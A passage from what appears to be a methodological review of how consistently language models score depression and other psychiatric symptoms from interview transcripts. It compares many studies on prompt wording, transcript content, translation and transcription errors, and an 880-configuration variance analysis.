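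High confidence did little to keep answers from changing under rewording. Mistral 7B assigned an average probability of 91% to its chosen answers, yet about 15% of rewordings changed them. This may be because confidence depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a model's logits would make its probabilities more extreme, but it would also double the shifts caused by rewording, so the same answers would change.

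All 16 models ran in compressed 4-bit form. The team repeated the test on eight of them with 16-bit weights and concluded that compression had little effect overall. But for Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, 3% of rewordings changed the answer with 16-bit weights and 7% did with 4-bit weights. A clinic that runs a compressed model should therefore test how wording affects the compressed version.

These rates don't translate directly into flip rates for depression screening. The team reworded the patient's case, which is closer to rewording the transcript than the instructions. Exam questions also have five separate answers, while a one-point change in a PHQ-8 rating often leaves the screening label unchanged.

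*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested reworded instructions for models that judge other models' answers. Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of a prompt, and three people checked whether each pair of prompts described the same task. Agreement between the judging models' verdicts under different prompts was still low.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a smaller study of exam questions, tested older models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT on MedMCQA. It reports that the models usually handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In one example, reordering a case changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. The study relied mainly on embedding similarity to check that rewordings kept the original meaning, and one of its synonym swaps replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body)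 with "stethoscope". Some of the failures may therefore come from rewordings that changed the meaning.

### Why studies disagree about prompts and repeats

Three studies compare the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of rerunning the same prompt, and their results seem to conflict. In one, almost all the variation came from reruns. In another, reruns gave closely matching results, but differently worded prompts did not. In the third, both effects were small.

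In the PHQ-8 test with invented patients, Keough described each patient only by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. One framing presented these details as a clinician's intake notes and the other as the patient's own description. The models answered each prompt 30 times.

In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) asked seven models to rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on attributes such as creativity and reliability. Each question had four wordings in English and four in Chinese, and most models answered each one eight times.

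In *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated*, Cohen, Yu and McDougal (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort 5,133 files of neuroscience simulation code into 19 categories. One prompt gave only the file and the categories, while the other added guidelines for choosing among them.

| | Invented patients | Humans and AI systems | Code files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Provider defaults | 0.7 | Not given in the methods |
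| Measure | Pairs of runs in different severity bands | Correlation of human–AI rating differences | Files with different labels |
| Same prompt repeated | 32% to 35% | 0.98 | 4.6% |
| Prompt changed | 37% | 0.53 | 8% to 9% |
| Kind of change | Framing | Wording and description of the scale | Added guidelines |

The tasks explain much of the difference. Keough's models had no interview to read, and people who share an income and a relationship status can have very different PHQ-8 scores, so a model asked to invent one such person can reasonably give varied answers. About one in five pairs of runs fell on opposite sides of the cut-off of 10, but that figure can't serve as an estimate for real screening, because a transcript gives the model far more information.

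High run-to-run variation can also hide the effect of a prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of models used as judges, points out that disagreement between two prompts includes the disagreement that each prompt would have with itself. The two can be separated. If p₁ and p₂ are one person's chances of screening positive under two prompts, then

disagreement between prompts − average disagreement within prompts = (p₁ − p₂)²

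Suppose a model labels a transcript positive 45% of the time under one prompt and 55% of the time under another. Two runs of the same prompt disagree 49.5% of the time, and two runs of different prompts disagree 50.5% of the time, so changing the prompt adds only one percentage point of disagreement. But if the model answers without reasoning first, setting the temperature to zero would produce a negative label under the first prompt and a positive label under the second every time.

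Keough concludes that nearly all the instability comes from random sampling. That fairly describes the disagreement between single runs, which rose by only about 3 percentage points when the framing could also vary. With just two categories, though, a 3-point rise in disagreement between prompts would mean that the chance of a positive result typically shifts by about 17 percentage points. The average PHQ-8 totals suggest a smaller effect, since they were 0.32 points higher with the intake notes and the largest difference for any model was 0.74 points (DeepSeek-V3).

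In Tian's study, wording clearly mattered much more than random sampling. In the median model, all valid answers to a repeated prompt were identical for 71% of prompts, and a single answer had an ICC of 0.93. That ICC describes the ratings themselves, while the correlation of 0.53 between wordings describes the differences between human and AI ratings. Those same differences had a correlation of 0.98 between odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats, as shown in the table, which is the fairer comparison with 0.53.

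Not all of Tian's wordings were strict paraphrases. They described the scale differently, and the fourth English version, which agreed least with the others, called a human "it". The questions are also vague, because there is no agreed answer to how creative "a human" is, and a model with little evidence may rely more on the phrasing. A PHQ-8 question about a symptom the speaker never mentions could cause the same problem.

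GPT-5.2's labels for the code files were more stable, perhaps because the code usually determines the answer. The added guidelines changed the assessment policy, so some of the label changes were probably corrections. Accuracy on 253 test files rose slightly, from 86.2% to 88.1%.

Cohen and colleagues also recorded how confident the human annotators were. Two runs of GPT-5.2 agreed on 95.3% of the files that annotators had labelled with high confidence and 94.4% of the others. For a smaller model, GPT-mini, results with and without guidelines in the prompt matched on 91.0% of the high-confidence files but only 81.9% of the others. In this study, changing the prompt identified difficult cases better than rerunning the same one.

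### Does the software misread the answers?

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from how a model's answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompts that varied the wording and sometimes the answer format. When the team scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether Gemma's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

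The team concludes that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of the evaluation method than a flaw in the models. That is convincing for average accuracy, because careful reading of the answers removes much of the variation. It is less convincing for individual answers, many of which still depend on the prompt. The team also had people mark the answers to 50 of the science questions under all 12 prompts. On 14% of those questions, Gemma was right under some prompts and wrong under others, even though its overall accuracy barely changed. Across all six question sets, which included answers from GPT-4.1 mini, this happened on 27% of questions.

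Whether this objection applies to a screening label depends on how the software obtains the label. Suppose a program looks for the word "positive" and records any answer without it as negative. If the model writes "positive" under one prompt and "the speaker probably has depression" under another, the label changes even though the model's judgement is the same.

In Tian's study, the software cut off each answer after 12 tokens, and 13.7% of answers contained no usable rating. For Mixtral 8x7B, 48.8% of answers had none, often because the cutoff came before the number. A reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, returned nothing in any of 1,024 attempts. An early version of the software also misread some refusals in Chinese as ratings of 1, because they contained a word for "a" that includes the character for "one". But the early and corrected versions disagreed on only 26 of 6,784 answers, so misreading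 cannot explain the large differences between wordings.

Alkaeed and colleagues' software read the probabilities of fixed answers instead of interpreting text, so the changes they found can't come from the software failing to recognise synonyms. But if a model would normally begin its answer with "The speaker", the letters A to D may share only a small part of the total probability, and the most likely letter may not match the answer the model would have written. This probably accounts for Gemma's swings in accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the uncompressed 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the four letters 79% of the probability, and the 4-bit version gave them 57%.

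A label that flips because software misread the model's answer affects the patient as much as any other flip, since the clinic acts on the label it receives. The cause matters for fixing the problem. Better software can recover a judgement that the model expressed in unexpected words, but it can't help if the judgement itself changes with the prompt.

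## What the transcript contains

A clinic can keep its prompt fixed and still get a different label by changing what the model reads. It might supply only the patient's side of the conversation, a different interview, a translation or just the first few minutes. Some of the resulting changes are desirable. If a patient first mentions sleeping badly halfway through an interview, a model should rate sleep problems higher after reading the whole interview than after reading only the first half. If the extra text is about the patient's favourite sport, the rating should stay the same.

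When there are two possible labels and a reference result to check them against, every flip either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so researchers can count the improvements. Suppose 20 of 100 labels flip when a model reads full interviews instead of first halves, and the number of correct labels rises from 70 to 76. Then 13 flips corrected mistakes and 7 introduced them. Most studies of transcript content report accuracy or average scores but not the number of flips.

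### What the interviewer gives away

In DAIC-WOZ, Ellie's next question depends partly on the participant's last answer. People who mention a diagnosis of depression hear follow-ups such as "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now". A reader could therefore guess a good deal about a participant from Ellie's questions alone.

In the paper *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso and colleagues tested whether software could do the same. They trained two kinds of classifier on 107 interviews, using either the participants' words or Ellie's, and tested them on another 35. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who are depressed with the share of depressed people who are flagged. They averaged the scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups. A perfect score is 1.

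Longformer, a language model for long documents, scored 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. A graph network, which links words to the interviews that contain them, scored 0.85 and 0.88. These scores are consistent with Longformer making nine mistakes with the participants' words and five with Ellie's, and the graph network making five and four, so the graph network gained very little from Ellie's words.

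Better evidence for a shortcut comes from which questions the classifiers used. Longformer scored 0.84 using only the second half of Ellie's questions, the same as with all of them, but only 0.60 using the first half. Ellie asks about past mental health problems in the second half. In one interview, the graph network relied on just four of her questions. These did not include "have you been diagnosed with depression", probably because Ellie also asks that of people who then answer no.

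*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to E-DAIC and to ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. It also tested the classifiers on interviews that had not been used to choose their settings.

| Interviews | Classifier | F1 from participant's words | F1 from interviewer's words |
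|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The Italian result is striking, but the DAIC-WOZ results are mixed. On the test set, Longformer did clearly better with the participants' words than with Ellie's. Even on the original 35 interviews, Longformer's advantage from Ellie's words fell from 0.12 in the first study to 0.02 in the second. So interviewers' questions can reveal the answer, but how much a classifier gains from them depends on the interviews and the classifier.

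These classifiers learned from labelled interviews which questions are associated with depression. A prompted language model has no such examples and has to infer what a question implies. Lin's models did this poorly, with a median AUC of 0.59 from Ellie's words alone.

A larger model did much better on transcripts of ordinary doctors' appointments. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, gave gpt-oss 120B automatic transcripts of 1,108 primary care visits recorded between 2002 and 2006. They asked it for the probability that each patient was at high risk of depression and compared its answers with PHQ-9 results. The AUC was 0.736 using only the patients' words, 0.743 using only the words of doctors and other staff, and 0.774 using both.

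The team suggests that doctors unconsciously echo depressed patients' language, for example by saying "I" more often. A simpler possibility is that some doctors already knew or suspected that the patient was depressed and asked about it. A model can reasonably use those questions as evidence. But the team cites an estimate that primary care doctors recognise only about half of depression cases, and a model that relied on doctors' suspicions would tend to miss the patients the doctors had missed, who have the most to gain from screening.

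### Structured and open interviews

A model can also give different ratings because one interviewer asked about a symptom and another didn't. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) studied people at high risk of schizophrenia. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rate 24 psychiatric symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7, and compared its ratings with assessments from the same visit. Some transcripts came from a semi-structured interview about psychotic symptoms, and others from open conversations.

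| | Structured | Open |
|---|---|---|
| English transcripts | 374 | 238 |
| ICC with the assessment | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of total scores | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Average error in the total | −1.3 | −10.4 |
| Median share of ratings within one point | 84% | 88% |

The last row is consistent with the others. The patients' average total was 38, or about 1.6 per symptom, so a model that rated nearly every symptom as absent would usually be within one point. Small errors in the same direction still add up across 24 symptoms.

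The ICCs of 0.73 and 0.42 are also less impressive than they look. They are consistency ICCs for the average of the model's score and the assessor's, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts them to about 0.57 and 0.27 for a single rating. The team compares the 0.73 with an ICC of 0.70 between human raters in an earlier study, but that study didn't specify which form of ICC it used. Because the 0.42 is a consistency ICC, it also doesn't reflect the 10-point underestimate in open interviews.

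Missing evidence probably explains much of the gap. o3-mini underestimated anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations from open conversations, where patients may not mention them unless someone asks. Its ratings of symptoms that depend on the patient's own report were more accurate with structured interviews. The type of interview made no clear difference for symptoms the interviewer observes, such as unusual movements. However, few visits included both interviews, so differences between patients may also have contributed.

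If nobody asks about hallucinations, scoring them as absent is a reasonable guess but a poor measurement. Scored this way, patients' results could fall by several points when a clinic switches from structured to open interviews, even if their health hasn't changed.

### Transcripts that already contain the answers

At the other extreme, the transcript can be the interview that produced the reference result. Suppose a clinician asks "Have you felt tired nearly every day?", the patient says yes, and the clinician records fatigue. A model that reads the exchange and also records fatigue has only repeated the clinician's scoring. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) calls this a mirror evaluation.

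They measured its effect with 110 people recruited at a university, who each had two interviews in one session. The first covered their life history, including work, relationships, health and coping. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about depression, and the number of yes answers was the reference score. Three models then estimated that score from each transcript at temperature zero.

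| Model | Correlation with the reference: diagnostic / life history | Correlation with PHQ-9: diagnostic / life history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 / 0.57 | 0.53 / 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The diagnostic interview's large advantage almost disappeared when the team compared the models' estimates with a separate questionnaire, the PHQ-9. That is roughly what one would expect from a model that copies the interview's score. The score had a correlation of 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so estimates that had a correlation of 0.90 with the score would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.52 with the PHQ-9 (0.90 × 0.58).

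Some of the advantage remained, though. Rank correlations with the PHQ-9 were 0.58 to 0.62 for the diagnostic interviews and 0.47 to 0.55 for the life histories. With 110 people, that difference could be due to chance, but it is still possible that direct questions about symptoms also give a model better information.

Li and colleagues argue that a mirror evaluation tests reliability, as a second human scorer would, rather than validity. I expect it to overstate stability too, because clear yes-or-no answers leave the model few borderline judgments. DAIC-WOZ avoids the most direct form of the problem, since participants filled in the PHQ-8 themselves before talking to Ellie.

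Some apparent errors arose because the model read the life-history transcript correctly but the transcript lacked the relevant fact. One participant described eating healthily and not being a picky eater, so the model recorded no appetite problem. The same person then reported a change in appetite in the diagnostic interview. Other mistakes were misreadings, such as treating past distress as a current symptom.

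### Helpful and unhelpful background

Clinics can give a model information beyond the patient's words, such as symptom definitions or a description of who the patients are. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such information using recordings from 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Llama 3.1 70B estimated each person's score on a post-traumatic stress questionnaire. The table shows results when the model estimated the total score directly, without example cases.

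| Added background | Correlation with questionnaire | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 11.02 |
| Description of the study | 0.470 | 9.66 |
| Definitions of symptom groups | 0.463 | 10.03 |
| Distribution of scores | 0.452 | 7.80 |
| Interview questions | 0.412 | 12.34 |

Information about the distribution of scores reduced the average error by about three points but hardly improved the correlation, so it must have mainly corrected the level or spread of the scores and left people in much the same order. This kind of correction could move many people across a fixed cut-off. It could also do harm in a clinic with sicker patients, which would need a different distribution.

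Adding the interview questions to the prompt made the estimates less accurate, and combining them with the definitions and a third kind of background gave a correlation of only 0.413. The effects of adding background also depended on what else was in the prompt. Adding three example cases lowered the correlation from 0.470 to 0.404 when the prompt described the study, but raised it from 0.452 to 0.478 when the prompt gave the distribution of scores.

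A patient's own history is another kind of background. Chen, Horga and Escola gave o3-mini earlier records for 153 patients with at least two visits. With the previous transcript and its score, the root-mean-square error was 6.32 points, compared with 7.19 for reusing the previous score. Using the current transcript alone was less accurate than reusing the previous score, and adding the previous transcript without its score did not fix this.

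The model seems to learn from the previous score how to translate this patient's way of talking into points on the scale. The previous score could also pull the new rating towards the old one, which would make a patient's scores steadier from visit to visit, even when the patient had improved or relapsed.

### Does irrelevant information change the score?

Kaliosis and colleagues chose background that might help, whereas Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, added details they considered clinically insignificant. They invented 50 psychiatric patients, each with 15 relevant features such as age, diagnosis and hours of sleep. They then added up to 50 insignificant features, five at a time, including eye color, favorite cuisine and whether the person liked chocolate.

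Four models estimated each patient's risk of hospitalisation under four framings of the prompt. One was neutral, one asked for explicit causal logic, one stressed the human impact and one asked for expert clinical judgement. With 11 versions of each profile and five runs of everything, the audit produced 44,000 scores. For each patient, model and framing,

instability = |average score with added details − average score without them|

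where each average covers five runs. The team then tested whether instability grew as the number of added details increased. The table gives the p-values.

| Model | Neutral | Logical | Human impact | Clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.012 |
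| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.673 | 0.005 | 0.954 |

The abstract reports a significant effect across all models and prompts, but the table doesn't support this. The team set a stricter significance threshold of about 0.0045 to allow for multiple tests, and only eight of the 16 model-prompt combinations meet it. Four of those are from GPT-4o mini, three from Llama and one from Claude. None are from Gemini, although its result for the human-impact framing comes very close.

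The team also reports that the first five details caused the largest jump in instability. The formula would produce a jump there even if the details had no effect. Instability starts at zero because the original profile is compared with itself, using the same five runs. Two separate sets of five runs on an unchanged profile would normally have different averages. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the average difference would be about 0.5s. A second set of runs without added details would have shown how much of the jump was random.

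Random variation of a constant size can't explain why instability kept growing for GPT-4o mini, so those results are stronger evidence that the added details affected its output. But some of those details, such as exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast, could reasonably affect a psychiatric risk estimate. A changed estimate may therefore be appropriate when they are added, though it is clearly a fault when the added detail is eye color.

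When the models listed each feature's contribution, they gave weight to both kinds. One answer added 0.5 to the risk for having a driving licence, which was described as a potential barrier to care. Another subtracted 0.1 for picking up litter. Such adjustments raised the risk for some patients and lowered it for others. The team could not check whether the listed weights determined the scores, and asking for each feature's contribution may have led the models to invent weights.

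The audit used invented profiles in list form and had no cut-off, so it can't supply a flip rate for interview screening. Real conversations are full of talk about food, pets and travel, but they also provide context that a list lacks. For example, a patient talking about food may describe no longer enjoying cooking, which is evidence of depression that a profile recording only a favourite cuisine would not contain.

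### The same words in another language

A faithful translation adds no information about the patient, so it should not change the label. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, tested this by translating English social media posts into Chinese. The posts already had one of four depression severity labels, from minimal to severe. Xu and Hu had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B classify both versions 30 times at temperature zero and took the most common answer.

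| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English / Chinese | 44.6% / 43.3% | 44.7% / 41.7% |
| Posts underestimated only in English | 11 | 17 |
| Posts underestimated only in Chinese | 43 | 46 |

Accuracy fell only slightly in Chinese, but both models became more likely to rate a post as less severe than its label, especially when the label was moderate or severe. GPT-4o overestimated 38 posts only in English and 19 only in Chinese. This drop in overestimates partly offset the rise in underestimates, which helps explain why overall accuracy changed so little.

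*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that the models assessed depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the information was in English rather than Chinese. An earlier study found a similar difference in people.

Xu and Hu changed the language of the instructions and the posts together, so either could have caused the shift. Translation can also soften expressions of distress, though a second translation method gave broadly similar results. Xu and Hu suggest that some differences may reflect how people in each culture talk about mental illness. That might justify reading a Chinese speaker's post differently, but it is a weak reason to rate an English post differently once it is translated.

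Keeping the instructions in English may help when the transcript is in another language. Chen, Horga and Escola used English instructions with 129 non-English transcripts, mostly Spanish and Korean. The ICC for structured interviews was 0.70, close to the 0.73 for English transcripts. For open interviews it was 0.63, well above the 0.42 for English. The English and non-English transcripts came from different patients, so the results can't show whether a given person's score would change with the language of the interview.

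### Length, pauses and transcription errors

Longer transcripts usually give a model more evidence. In the primary care study, gpt-oss had an AUC of 0.736 when given all of the patient's speech and 0.675 when given only the first 128 tokens, about an eighth of the average patient's total. The opening of a visit is informative for its length, perhaps because patients begin with what is bothering them.

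The best choice of speaker also depended on transcript length. When Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues used only the first 128 tokens, including the doctor's words lowered the AUC from 0.675 to 0.611, presumably because they left less room for the patient's. With the full transcript, including the doctor's words raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.774. A clinic whose software cuts off long transcripts could therefore get worse results by including both speakers.

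Transcript length can also bias scores. Lin found that talkative participants screened positive more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. They may have revealed more symptoms, or their longer transcripts may have contained more statements that the models misclassified as symptoms.

A transcript can also record how someone speaks. Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the Lines*, compared two kinds of transcript for 154 German speakers aged 49 to 89 being assessed for dementia. Professional typists produced one, following detailed rules for marking pauses, emphasis and filler words. Whisper produced the other, and software inserted the length of each pause in seconds. Three models rated dementia and depression from 0 to 4.

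| Model | Average dementia error: typed / automatic | Average depression error: typed / automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 | 1.29 / 1.17 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| DeepHermes | 1.35 / 1.20 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| Qwen3 | 1.46 / 1.39 | 0.65 / 0.66 |

The automatic transcripts gave better dementia ratings with all three models, while the depression ratings barely changed for two of them. Their timed pauses may have helped, since slow speech can be a sign of cognitive decline, but the team changed the transcript source and the pause notation together. Testing automatic transcripts without the timings would have separated the two effects.

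Speech recognition can add words as well as lose them. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) warns that Whisper and similar systems sometimes produce phrases that nobody spoke, and the team used typed transcripts to avoid the problem. A likely example appears in Watawana and colleagues' automatic transcripts, where the line "Thanks for watching!" is attributed to Ellie in the middle of an interview about coping with emotions.

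Some transcription errors would probably do no harm, while losing the "not" from "I'm not sleeping" could reverse a symptom rating. Word error rate counts both as a few wrong words. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians judge the clinical impact of errors in transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. Word error rate and the other standard measures they tested correlated poorly with the clinicians' judgements.

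The primary care results fit that finding. There, gpt-oss reached an AUC of 0.774 despite an estimated word error rate of 45%, although placeholders for names and other differences in notation probably inflated that rate. In the Scottish recordings, the loss of "erm" from the transcripts coincided with slightly better anxiety estimates from Phi-4. Lin measured the effect on labels directly and found that replacing typed transcripts with automatic ones changed a median of 5% of screening decisions, but 37% in the worst case, so a clinic can't assume its own configuration will be stable.

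## Comparing 880 configurations on the same interviews

Most of the studies described so far changed one or two parts of a configuration, and each used its own models and texts, so their results can't show which part matters most. Lin varied five parts and applied every combination to the same 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews.

### Eleven models, each used in 80 ways

| Part of the configuration | Options |
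|---|---|
| Model (with billions of parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3, 7 and 14), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3), Llama 3.1 (8), Mistral (7), Phi-3.5 mini (3.8), a version of DeepSeek-R1 (7), gpt-oss (20) |
| Wording | Five instructions |
| Way of answering | Rate eight symptoms with digits, letters or reversed letters, or give one total from 0 to 24 |
| Transcript | The participant's words only, or the whole conversation |
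| Scoring rule | Expected value, or most likely answer |

Lin tried two wordings in addition to the questionnaire's own, the psychiatrist wording and the rule that scores undiscussed symptoms as absent. One asks the model to answer as the participant would, and the other asks it to use every cue, including tone and what the participant avoids. Of the four alternatives to the questionnaire's own wording, only the psychiatrist wording keeps the questionnaire's assessment rules.

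Four ways of answering, five wordings, two transcript versions and two scoring rules make 80 configurations per model, or 880 across all models. Both scoring rules use the same probabilities, so they don't need separate prompts. Each model answered 125 prompts about each version of each transcript, for a total of about 520,000 prompts across the study.

Lin registered seven predictions and finalized the analysis code before comparing any output with the questionnaires. Five held, though some were easy to meet. One of the easy ones was that the share of people screening positive would differ by at least 30 percentage points between configurations, and it ranged from 0% to 100%. The prediction that models reading only Ellie's words would reach a median AUC above 0.60 failed after Lin found and regenerated two faulty outputs, which lowered the median from 0.61 to 0.59. The other failed prediction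 concerned recalibration.

Lin then ran the locked procedure once on 86 new interviews from the extended set, E-DAIC. Only the participants' words were available, which halved the number of configurations to 440. The new interviews came from the same laboratory, and 68 of the 86 participants were men. This run tests whether the results hold for new people, but not whether they hold in a clinic.

### Which configurations belong in the comparison?

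Two configurations drawn at random from the 880 gave a participant different labels 44% of the time. That figure depends on which configurations Lin included, and their AUCs ranged from 0.34, which is worse than chance, to 0.88. Lin therefore repeated the calculation for narrower sets.

| Configurations included | Number | Pairwise disagreement | In the new interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 44% | 43% |
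| AUC of at least 0.70 | 540 | 40% | 40% |
| One standard configuration per model | 11 | 32% | 32% |
| "Defensible core" | 44 | 31% | 30% |
| Most accurate model only | 80 | 24% | 26% |
| AUC, sensitivity and specificity all at least 0.70 | 75 | 12% | Not reported |

The "defensible core" contains configurations that a careful clinic might choose without seeing any results. They use either the questionnaire's own wording or the psychiatrist wording, with digits, expected values and summed symptom ratings. They exclude letters and changes in assessment policy, but their results still disagreed for 31% of participants.

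Nearly all of that disagreement is between models. In the core, 93% of the possible pairs combine two different models, and using one configuration per model gives almost the same level of disagreement. The 31% is therefore roughly the disagreement to expect between two clinics that each made sensible choices but picked different models. It is much less informative about a clinic that has settled on one model. The core also includes configurations regardless of their accuracy, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.87.

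The 12% in the last row is the most favourable result, but Lin identified those 75 configurations using the same participants' questionnaires. A clinic would need questionnaire results from its own patients to find them. Even across these configurations, 53% of participants received a positive label from at least one and a negative label from another.

No participant could have received the same label from all 880 configurations, because some flagged everyone and others flagged nobody. But for 91% of participants, the share of configurations that gave a positive screen was between 20% and 80%. The disagreement extended beyond borderline cases. Participants who scored 4 or less on the PHQ-8 screened positive under 35% of the configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, mainly because many configurations over-rated everyone.

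### Changing one choice at a time

Lin isolated the effect of each choice by comparing pairs of configurations that differed only in that choice. For reversed letters, 220 pairs were available. The table gives the median share of labels that changed at the cut-off of 10 and the range covering the middle half of the pairs. The last two rows give the maximum instead of that range.

| Choice changed | Median labels changed | Middle half of pairs | Median in the new interviews |
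|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 17–63% | 35% |
| Next size in the same model family | 28% | 13–47% | 30% |
| One overall rating instead of eight symptoms | 24% | 10–49% | 21% |
| Unmentioned symptoms scored as absent | 21% | 8–35% | 23% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 7–55% | 26% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 5–25% | 12% |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 3–19% | Not tested |
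| Answer as the participant | 8% | 2–14% | 8% |
| Use tone and other cues | 8% | 2–17% | 9% |
| Psychiatrist persona | 7% | 2–13% | 6% |
| Most likely answer instead of expected value | 4% | 1–8% | 3% |
| Different software and compression (Qwen2.5 7B only) | 21% | Maximum 35% | Not tested |
| Automatic instead of typed transcript | 5% | Maximum 37% | Not tested |

Lin added these comparisons after seeing the confirmation results, so they are exploratory. The medians were similar in both sets of interviews, but the effects varied widely between pairs. Reversing the letters changed at most 7% of labels in a quarter of the pairs and at least 55% in another quarter. A clinic therefore can't use the medians to predict the effects on its own configuration. It also can't add them to estimate the combined effect of two changes, because the changes may affect the same people or cancel each other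 out.

The psychiatrist persona is the closest of these to a paraphrase, and it changed 7% of labels. Changing the model changed much more. When Lin regrouped the same prompts into different batches, only one label in 500 changed, so the persona's effect was about 35 times as large. None of the five wordings is a strict paraphrase of another, and Lin lists the effect of clinically equivalent rewordings as an open question.

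The result for switching models may partly reflect different software. Three of the Qwen models ran uncompressed in one program, while the other eight models ran compressed in another, so 24 of the 55 possible pairs of models also differ in software. Given the 21% change when Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B both ways, the software could account for a good part of the difference in those pairs.

Moving up one size within the Qwen family changed 21% to 25% of labels, but moving from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B changed 73%. The smaller Llama model flagged a median of 97% of participants and the larger one 24%, so almost all the changed labels went from positive to negative.

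### Dividing the variance

Flip counts don't show how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between people. Generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing, answers that question by dividing a score into parts:

score = overall average + person + model + wording + format + interactions + error

The person part is how far someone's average across all configurations lies above or below the overall average. The model, wording and format parts are defined the same way. An interaction is the difference between the actual score for a combination, such as a person and a model, and the score expected from adding their separate parts to the overall average. Suppose the overall average is 9, a participant averages 11 and a model averages 12. The model's expected score for this participant is 9 + 2 + 3 = 14. If the actual score is 15, the person-by-model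 interaction is 1 point.

The variance of each part is called a variance component. Lin estimated these components from the 330 configurations that add up expected symptom ratings, and included transcript version as another part.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model × format | 15.8% |
| Person | 10.5% |
| Person × model | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Format | 5.9% |
| Model × wording | 4.2% |
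| Other interactions that involve the person | 12.8% |
| Everything else | 5.0% |

The choice of model explained almost three times as much of the variance as stable differences between people did. Adding every interaction that involves the person raises the person's share to only 31%. The ratio of model to person variance stayed between 1.9 and 6.3 when Lin left out each developer's models in turn. In the new interviews, the model accounted for 26.2% of the variance and the person for 13.0%.

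The large model-by-format interaction means that changing the answer format shifted scores by different amounts in different models. Including Ellie's words changed 11% of labels, but the transcript version had no component of its own, so her words must have raised scores for some people and models and lowered them for others.

The person share is small partly because the configurations, taken together, gave people similar scores. The standard deviation is 1.6 points for the person part and 2.6 points for the model part. The participants' own PHQ-8 totals varied far more. Of the 189 participants, 86 scored 4 or less and 27 scored 15 or more, which implies a standard deviation between 5 and 6 points. The use of expected values probably makes the configurations' scores more similar, because a model that is unsure between "not at all" and "nearly every day" produces a rating near the middle.

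### Two coefficients

Generalizability theory summarises the components in two coefficients. With V for variance,

generalizability = V(person) / [V(person) + V(person interactions)]

dependability = V(person) / [V(person) + V(person interactions) + V(everything else)]

The generalizability and dependability coefficients extend the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs, respectively, to several sources of variation at once. Generalizability measures how closely another configuration would reproduce the ranking of people. Dependability measures how closely it would reproduce their scores, which matters more when screening uses a fixed cut-off.

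In squared points, Lin's person component is 2.44, the interactions involving the person add up to 4.83, and everything else comes to 15.85. For one configuration,

generalizability = 2.44 / (2.44 + 4.83) = 0.34

dependability = 2.44 / (2.44 + 4.83 + 15.85) = 0.11

Averaging over 11 models divides the model component of the error by 11, and averaging over three formats as well divides the model-by-format component by 33. The next table gives Lin's projections, which also average over the two transcript versions, so their generalizability starts slightly higher.

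| Models | Wordings | Formats | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
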